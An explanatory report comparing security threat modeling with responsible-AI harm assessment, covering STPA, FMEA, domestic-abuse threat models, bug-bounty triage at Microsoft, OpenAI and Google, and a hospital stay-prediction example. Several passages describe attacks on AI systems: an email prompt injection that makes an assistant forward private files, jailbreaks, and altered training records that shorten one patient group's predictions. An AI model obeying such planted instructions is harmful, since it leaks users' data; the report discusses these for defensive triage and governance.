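| Purpose | Lists what stakeholders could lose, the hazards that could cause each loss, and what the team can control | A patient could lose their health if the hospital gives their bed away too soon |
| Control diagram | Draws who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback the controller gets | The model advises staff, staff assign beds, and the length of each stay goes back into the training data |
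| Unsafe control actions | Considers whether each action could be dangerous if someone takes it, doesn't take it, mistimes it, or continues it for too long or too short a time | Staff reassign the bed too early |
| Loss scenarios | Works out how each unsafe action could come about | The feedback shows when patients left but not whether they had recovered |

The last row can also lead an analyst to the low-income patients, but in a different way. With Microsoft's guide, someone on the team had to know that poorer patients sometimes leave early. An analyst using STPA only has to notice that the feedback is the same whether a patient recovered or left for another reason. The analyst then turns each scenario into a safety requirement, which here might be to record why patients leave.

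STPA can cover attacks too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that helps engineers analyze hazards. The resulting list includes a tampered system description that steers the analysis, a call to the language model that the tool never logs, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. A security team would recognize the first as tampering, and the second could lead to repudiation, but the third can happen without an attacker.

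### Safety engineering applied to machine learning

Shalaleh Rismani has led three studies of whether such methods suit machine learning. Two of them also cover failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method from the 1940s. In FMEA, a team lists the ways each part or step could fail, rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings. Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail randomly and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design.

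Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes and then discussed it with the participant for ten. Participants liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA, and many appreciated that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they could lose. But they doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. One product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Another participant pointed out that nobody knows whether some future harms are 10% or 90% likely, which is a problem for FMEA but not for STPA.

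These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they show that the methods appeal to practitioners but not that the methods work. The second study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied both methods to text-to-image software, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had helped to develop or evaluate such software. It covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the finished product to plan a video.

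FMEA yielded 47 failures and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions, with some findings appearing in both. For example, a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, which often come from marginalized groups, and the software might then work poorly for artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. The responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, or the product team might never see the results from the filters. A threat model would probably miss such a delay, which could let through as much harmful content as an attack.

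Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The same person used both methods on the same material, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. The study didn't compare them with ordinary brainstorming or with a quicker exercise such as Harms Modeling. It shows that safety methods can find social harms, but not that they find more than other methods would.

In the 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin-dosing system that learns from experience, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps carried over, but the analysts also had to count losses such as privacy and creativity and consider how a model might change after retraining. They also found that a model's role depends on the rules for its use. The sepsis model advises physicians if they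 can ignore it, but effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow its alarms.

STPA is a strong candidate for a single process, since it covers accidents, attacks and organizational failures without guessing at likelihood. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* suggests that cost limits its use, rather than doubts about its value. A deeper difficulty is that the analyst must first decide what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is one, but as Rismani and colleagues point out, people disagree about the harms of AI. In Amsterdam, city officials could have listed undetected errors as the loss, while the Participation Council could have listed the profiling of welfare applicants, and STPA would have analyzed either one thoroughly.

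In their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues also argue that STPA or FMEA could make software that guesses a person's gender marginally safer, but that neither method can determine whether anyone should automate the task.

### Threat models for domestic abuse

Researchers who study abuse have applied threat modeling to a different kind of adversary. Turk, Talas and Hutchings' *Threat Me Right* (2025) presents HARMS, a checklist developed at the University of Cambridge. The adversary in HARMS may be a partner who lives with the victim, has a valid account and needs no technical skill. The table gives their examples for a smart speaker and the STRIDE categories they consider similar.

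| HARMS category | What an abusive partner could do | Similar STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Set alarms to go off late at night | None |
| Access and infiltration | Use spoken commands to send messages from the owner's account | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| Restrictions | Give another adult a child's account and turn on parental controls | Denial of service |
| Manipulation and tampering | Delete appointments so that the victim feels forgetful | Tampering |
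| Surveillance | Call the speaker from elsewhere and listen in | Information disclosure |

Since four of the five categories have a counterpart in STRIDE, the main difference is whom the analyst imagines as the attacker. When Turk and colleagues analyzed the same speaker with STRIDE, they mostly thought of technical attacks, such as disconnecting the mute button, installing fake firmware or sending voice commands with a laser. But they also noted, under repudiation, that an abuser could hide actions to gaslight someone, though they argue elsewhere that gaslighting doesn't fit existing frameworks well. An analyst who already understands domestic abuse can evidently find a good deal of it with STRIDE. HARMS should help analysts who lack that understanding, but this is untested, because its inventors did both analyses themselves, on one device.

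A similar model by Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer covers five kinds of abuse, and Turk and colleagues find only two of them in STRIDE. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) extends that model to connected medical devices. For instance, an abuser with a login could block a victim's treatment, or alter the readings a device sends to a clinic so that doctors misdiagnose the victim for years.

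HARMS can't serve as the merged process, because it only covers harm that somebody intends. In the hiring filter example, it would help a team find the recruiter who uses the search box to stalk someone, but not the women whom the filter ranks too low. *Human HARMS*, by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, recommends using several threat modeling methods together rather than replacing the others with HARMS.

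Human-centered threat modeling, another branch of this research, addresses Shostack's complaint by starting with the people at risk. Researchers learn from participants what worries them, how they protect themselves and what gets in their way (*Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, 2025). *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) takes this approach with young Chinese women who live alone. These studies can reveal pressures that engineers wouldn't think of, such as social norms that make it risky to complain. But the threats they find depend on the participants' situation, so they are harder to turn into a checklist for the next product.

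### The dispute over red teaming

The same disagreement extends to testing. In security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test how well an organization detects and responds to it. AI companies also use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf considers this a misnomer and would call it boundary testing or stress testing, because it explores what the model might do to people rather than how well it withstands an attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialized form of security red teaming, since attackers target the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. It cites a review in which none of 69 papers on security red teams described exploiting an AI component, and none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported scanning a system for ordinary weaknesses. These findings are a good reason for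 the two kinds of team to work together against attackers, but a weaker reason to treat all harmful outputs as security problems. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that security red teams mainly consider harm to organizations, and they recommend consulting psychologists about risks to mental health.

### What a merged process gains and risks losing

Standards bodies are also starting to merge the vocabulary. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* from W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, uses "threat" for security and privacy threats, misuse of functions that work as intended, and harms to people.

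A merged process would let a team describe the system once and see how security problems and other harms affect each other. Security specialists would learn which errors hurt people most, and therefore which data an attacker could do the most damage by altering. Harm assessors would learn when a defense has side effects, such as the random numbers that protected patients' privacy but distorted a small group's cancer rate. The team could also notice possible victims of an attack whom the harm assessment had missed, such as the past patients the hospital bed team left off its list.

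However, the broader meaning of "threat" is ambiguous. If a company announces that it has addressed the threats to its hiring filter, a reader can't tell whether anyone tested the filter for bias. Khlaaf's stricter definitions avoid this confusion, whether or not one accepts her wider proposal.

A single list would also make harms compete with security flaws for the same time and money. Many security flaws have a known fix, such as a second login step. The problem affecting low-income patients might require new data, a different model or a decision not to use a model at all. A team with a deadline would probably fix the login first, and its progress report would look good even though the patients' problem remained.

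Merging the two processes could also make assessments less public. If a Canadian questionnaire also explained how to fool the hiring filter, it would have to stay private, and rejected applicants could not read the rest of it. Finally, a security review would have been a poor place for Amsterdam's Participation Council to question whether the city should build Smart Check at all.

Merging the lists, documents and decisions causes most of these losses, while most of the gains come from sharing information. Teams could therefore work from one system diagram and exchange findings, but keep separate prompts and reports. For the hospital bed system, one conversation with a security analyst might have put the past patients back on the list.

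## How organizations divide the work between security and responsible-AI teams

Even if teams share a diagram and exchange findings, someone still has to decide which problems to fix first and who will fix them. Microsoft's published rules for handling reported flaws in AI systems treat a security hole very differently from a biased prediction.

### How Microsoft rates reported flaws

Microsoft rates AI security flaws mainly by what an attacker could do with them, and also considers how easy they are to exploit. In one form of prompt injection, an attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the recipient's AI assistant follows them and forwards private files to the attacker. Microsoft rates this flaw "Critical" if the attack works without the recipient clicking on anything, and "Important", one level lower, if it requires a click.

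Other attackers extract information from a model by querying it. The severity of these flaws depends on how confidential the information is.

| Reported flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection steals another user's data without a click | Critical |
| Prompt injection steals another user's data after a click | Important |
| Someone copies a confidential model by querying it | Critical |
| Someone reconstructs confidential records from the training data | Important |
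| Someone works out that a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| The system gives some demographic groups worse service | None |

The last row falls under fairness, one of eleven kinds of "content-related issues". Others include hate speech, self-harm and help with chemical or biological weapons. For these, Microsoft only decides whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available elsewhere.

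Severity ratings help engineers decide which flaws to fix first. A Critical flaw belongs at the front of the queue, but "in scope" means only that someone will look into the report. The same label applies to a chatbot that swears and one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Microsoft may well rank such cases internally, and it describes the area as still emerging, so the published table doesn't prove that it neglects them. But a product manager with time for one fix could more easily defend choosing the flaw with a rating.

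The ratings also don't closely match the harm to people. Copying a confidential model is rated Critical, although the victim is a company. Working out that a particular person had surgery at a hospital is rated only Moderate, though it could be the worse harm if that person had kept the operation secret.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the first version of these rules, counts a wrong answer as a vulnerability only if someone altered a valid input in a way that consistently produces wrong answers and affects security. If a model is wrong about poorer patients without any such alteration, its errors don't count as a vulnerability, however many patients they affect.

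The first version also excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees. This makes sense for theft, since nobody else loses anything, but less sense when a teenager talks a chatbot into giving advice on self-harm, because the teenager is the one in danger. Self-harm is now one of the content categories, though none of them has an assigned severity.

### Three teams at Microsoft

Microsoft's central teams deal with different stages of a product's life. The Office of Responsible AI works mostly before release. It runs the Sensitive Use reviews, which have covered more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. In 2025 it also started a program on new capabilities that formal policy may not cover yet, such as agents that operate a computer. The AI Red Team attacks the company's own products and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

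The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems that people report. In 2025, more than 11,000 submissions led to about 600 full cases. According to Microsoft, 28% of those cases were "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% were "not a safety harm". People outside the company who submit reports, many of them security researchers, evidently find it hard to tell what belongs in the system.

Security and responsible-AI teams also work together. For Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, the Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team jointly identified the main risks, including hidden instructions, harmful content and inaccurate work. Its safeguards address both security and responsible-AI risks. Cowork warns the user when it detects possible planted instructions in a document, and it refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Security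 reviewers alone would have had little reason to add the refusal, because a manager who asks for an evaluation may have permission to see every file involved.

Microsoft also keeps a central catalog of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychological risks, and matches it to the rules for reported flaws. Responsible-AI "champions" in the product groups help their colleagues apply the company's Standard. The company's president and its chief technology officer lead a council of senior executives from across the business, which meets quarterly. Security and responsible-AI teams could in principle take a dispute to this council, though few product teams would want to escalate a bias report that far.

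### How OpenAI and Google sort reports

OpenAI pays outsiders who find problems through two programs, one for security and one for safety. It added the safety program in March 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*). OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The safety and security teams both sort the submissions and can move them between the programs.

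The safety program is still narrow. It excludes ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Bias in a hiring model would be unlikely to meet either condition, because the harm falls on applicants, who aren't the model's users, and the fix might be to use a different model.

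Google's AI bug bounty handles security and abuse reports together. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a single panel uses one reward table and pays the highest amount a report could earn under either heading. The program excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and alignment problems. Google asks people to report content problems through the product itself. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible.

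| | Security flaw | Abuse that breaks no security control | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investigates and rates severity | Investigates if in scope | Investigates if in scope |
| OpenAI | Security program | Safety program, or security if the teams reroute it | Excluded unless it demonstrably affects safety or abuse |
| Google | Reward program | Same program and panel | Reporting tools inside the product |

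SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a vulnerability program isn't "the right format" for content problems. That is reasonable for rewards, because a bounty pays for finding a flaw that the company can fix once, while people can produce new jailbreaks almost without end. But a reporting button inside a product is only useful to people who use the product.

Microsoft and Google also draw the line in different places. Microsoft treats prompt injection as a security flaw when it lets an attacker steal data, while Google's program excludes prompt injection, at least as a content problem. The same report could therefore go to a security team at Microsoft but to a feedback form at Google.

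### Britain's institute drops "safety"

In February 2025, the British government narrowed the work of its AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests advanced AI models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

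One argument for a narrow remit is that few people can judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and a government can give its own experts access to secret information. But somebody else then has to test for bias, because a company that relied on the institute alone could get a good report without learning whom its model treats unfairly. Microsoft has an agreement with the institute on testing Microsoft's models, and it also worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risks.

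### Who answers for a risk under the EU's code

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key purpose of risk governance is to make clear who in an organization is responsible for managing risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, does this without mentioning responsible-AI teams. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

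The chapter, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full, divides the work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or of product, and managers under them |
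| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The risk officer must not also run research or product development, because the same executive could end up deciding both whether a model is safe and whether it ships on time. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as assigning oversight to a single board member.

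The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies these four responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying, and concentrates on them. It interprets the wording using general principles of EU law, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a checklist. The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk officer needs time on the company's computers to test a large model.

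The code's most useful idea for other organizations is probably that the people who build a product own its risks. Neither a security team nor a responsible-AI team can usually retrain a model or delay a launch by itself. If the head of product is responsible for both stolen passwords and biased predictions, neither problem can go unaddressed just because each advisory team thought the other was handling it.

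However, the code covers systemic risks, not bias in general. It names four that every company must consider: loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists discriminatory bias only as a tendency that could lead to a systemic risk. Companies must also consider non-discrimination when they look for further systemic risks, but a risk counts only if it is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU market. A company could therefore fill all four roles and still have nobody responsible for bias in an ordinary model.

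The drafters use the term "risk modelling" for working out how a risk could come about, because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### What testers say about their own organizations

An organization chart doesn't show whether anyone listens to the people on it. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harmful behavior or worked closely with those who did. The participants included company employees, contractors and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The main interviews averaged 46 minutes. Two members of the research team coded the transcripts independently and then resolved their disagreements.

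Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win "because it would avoid a lot of potential trouble". Another tester's team got into the system behind a weather forecasting tool and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the managers ordered the team to stop the attacks.

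Some companies tested only what regulators would check. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, people gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to "only consumers".

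Testers also had little power. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support.

The study had too few participants, all in one country, to show how common any of this is. Chinese content rules probably explain the long lists of banned terms, but the pressure to finish on time is unlikely to be unique to China. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying the people who will use the product. Testing early matters even more for a biased model than for a security flaw, because a team can often patch a bug in the last week but can't collect a year of better data in that time.

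One finding supports keeping some distance between testers and developers. A participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the weaknesses that the training suggested and became less creative.

### Engineers who think responsible AI isn't their problem

Most people who build AI have no formal role on a security or responsible-AI team. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organization in 2023, and on interviews with two members of its responsible-AI governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had written templates, trained people and coached them individually, with little effect.

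One data scientist filled in the part of a template that traced her data sources, because she needed it for her own task, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. Another team completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said there were none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe.

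They then tried to make the harms harder to dismiss. Their software gives a language model a description of an engineer's own project and has it write short stories about unexpected ways the project could hurt someone. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. The AI puts off repairs to an elevator that a disabled employee depends on because hardly anyone else uses it, and he eventually gets trapped inside. The error is much like the one in the hospital bed system, since the elevator's records show how often people used it but not how badly anyone needed it.

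In an experiment, 29 practitioners, most with no particular interest in responsible AI, worked on the fairness questions from Microsoft's impact assessment. Those who saw the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. But a longer list isn't necessarily better, and the software is designed to pick the most severe stories, which could draw attention away from less dramatic but more likely harms. It is also unknown whether the effect lasts, which Nahar and colleagues acknowledge by calling it an early sign of change.

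The study matters for the division of work because a responsible-AI team can't review a problem that nobody mentions. If the engineer on the hospital project writes "not applicable" beside fairness, the team may never hear about a fairness problem.

When a hospital adopts an AI system, McNamara writes in *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, governance staff discuss privacy notices, vendors and human oversight, while security staff want to know how the hospital would notice if someone were slowly making the system's answers worse. He draws on 20 years as a nurse practitioner and a second career hunting for intruders on US Army networks. He has also watched care teams get so used to an AI system that "the recommendation becomes the decision". That problem arguably belongs to both groups, since a nurse who has stopped questioning the system won't catch its mistakes or an attacker's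 changes.

### Where four hospital problems should go

HEROS, the imaginary system in Microsoft's guide that predicts hospital stays, illustrates how an organization could divide issues between the two teams. It could sort most of them by asking whether someone has broken or bypassed a security control, and whether people would still be at risk after the security team fixed the vulnerability.

| Problem | Control broken? | Still a risk after the security fix? | Who leads |
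|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse hacks the shift rota | Yes | No | Security |
| Low-income patients get predictions that are too short | No | Yes | Responsible AI |
| An insurer uses the predictions to deny benefits | Depends on how it got them | Yes | Responsible AI, with lawyers |
| Someone alters records, which shortens one group's predicted stays | Yes | Yes | Both |

The hacked rota is the simplest case. The security team finds out how the nurse got in, restores the rota and closes the route. Somebody should also check whether any ward was short of staff in the meantime, but the hospital's managers can do that.

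The problem affecting low-income patients goes to the responsible-AI team, which has to establish how long those patients needed to stay. The product team then has to change the data or the model. If an outsider reported the problem, it would probably count as a fairness issue under Microsoft's published rules and have no severity rating to help persuade the product team to prioritize it.

In the insurer's case, the security team first checks the access logs to see whether the insurer had permission to receive the predictions. If it did, the remedy is to forbid the insurer by contract from using them to deny benefits, or to stop sharing them. If the predictions leaked, closing the leak still wouldn't help a patient whose claim the insurer has already refused. The responsible-AI team should therefore lead in both cases, with lawyers who can challenge the refusals.

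### Why the altered records need both teams

Suppose HEROS learns from 10,000 patient records, 500 of which belong to patients with kidney disease. Those 500 patients each stayed six days, and the other patients stayed four days on average. An attacker changes 200 of the kidney patients' records from six days to two. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model predicts the average recorded stay for each group. All of these numbers are invented.

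| Average recorded stay | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 patients | 4.1 days | 4.02 days |
| 500 patients with kidney disease | 6 days | 4.4 days |

The overall average falls by less than two hours, so a security analyst who monitored the data as a whole might see nothing unusual. The drop of 1.6 days for kidney patients is obvious only to someone who compares groups of patients, which is normally the responsible-AI team's job.

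That team would then have trouble explaining the short stays. An attacker could have altered the records, or the hospital might have started moving kidney patients to another ward. If the team assumed ordinary bias, it might give the longer stays more weight in training and consider the problem solved, while any attacker could still get in and alter more records. The security team can compare the records with a backup and check who changed them.

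The two teams also need each other to prove that the attack affected the model. In the first version of its rules, Microsoft counted altered training data as a vulnerability only if the alteration had a demonstrable effect on the finished model. The way to demonstrate this is to train the model twice, once on the altered records and once on the backup. The security team supplies the backup, and the responsible-AI team knows which group's results to compare between the two models.

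Now suppose that clinicians review the cases and conclude that kidney patients need seven days. The altered model's prediction is 2.6 days too short, and the shortfall has two parts:

7 − 4.4 = (6 − 4.4) + (7 − 6) = 1.6 + 1

The attacker caused 1.6 days of the shortfall in the predictions. The remaining day was there before the attack, perhaps because the ward was always short of beds. The security team could restore every record, confirm that the model behaves exactly as it did before the attack, and close the case while the predictions were still a day too short.

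Somebody also has to find the kidney patients who lost their beds too early while the altered model was running. The security team can work out the dates, but clinicians have to judge who needs a follow-up appointment.

The backup won't always answer the question. McNamara points out that altered training data can make a model behave wrongly from its first day, so there may be no normal period to compare it with. If the attacker changed the records before anyone made the backup, a model trained on the backup would have the same error. The clinicians' estimate of seven days would then be the only sign that anything was wrong, and it wouldn't reveal the cause.

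### Separate teams, one team or one place to report

Fully separate security and responsible-AI teams can each hire specialists and develop their own methods, and people outside a project may spot things that its developers no longer see. But a problem reported to one team may not reach the other. Suppose a physician reports that kidney patients keep going home too soon. The security team looks for a break-in, finds no sign of one and closes the report as "not a vulnerability". That decision is defensible, but the responsible-AI team might never hear about the report.

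A single team would avoid that handover, but it would probably prioritize security work over bias work most of the time, as it would with a merged list of threats and harms. Britain openly decided that its institute should put bias aside, but a company could end up doing the same through decisions about individual tickets, without anyone deciding that bias mattered less.

For most organizations that can afford two teams, the best arrangement seems to be keeping them separate with a shared intake. OpenAI's two bounty programs already work roughly like this for outside reports, because either team can pass a case to the other. McNamara argues for something similar inside organizations. He wants security staff involved when a hospital chooses and plans a system, not only after something goes wrong, but he doesn't expect every privacy specialist to think like an attacker.

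When teams share an intake, they can pass a report back and forth, so each case needs a named person who keeps it until someone else accepts it. A case like the altered records needs a lead from each team and should stay open until both agree to close it. The people who sort the reports need to know something about both security and responsible AI, which is expensive when there are thousands of reports. A small hospital might have to give the whole job to one person and pay for outside advice on difficult cases.

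The intake also needs a way to compare a data theft with a biased prediction. A scale based on the effects on people could cover both, using factors like those in Mantelero's method for rating harm to rights. A patient who is discharged from the hospital too early could then rank alongside a patient whose records are stolen. The ratings would still require judgment, but no more than a security team already uses to decide how easy a flaw is to exploit.

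Finally, a shared intake can only sort the problems it receives, and the low-income patients wouldn't report any because they don't know the model exists. The responsible-AI team's test results should therefore go into the same queue as outside reports. A large gap in error rates between two groups of patients would then have a rating, an owner and a deadline, even if nobody had complained.
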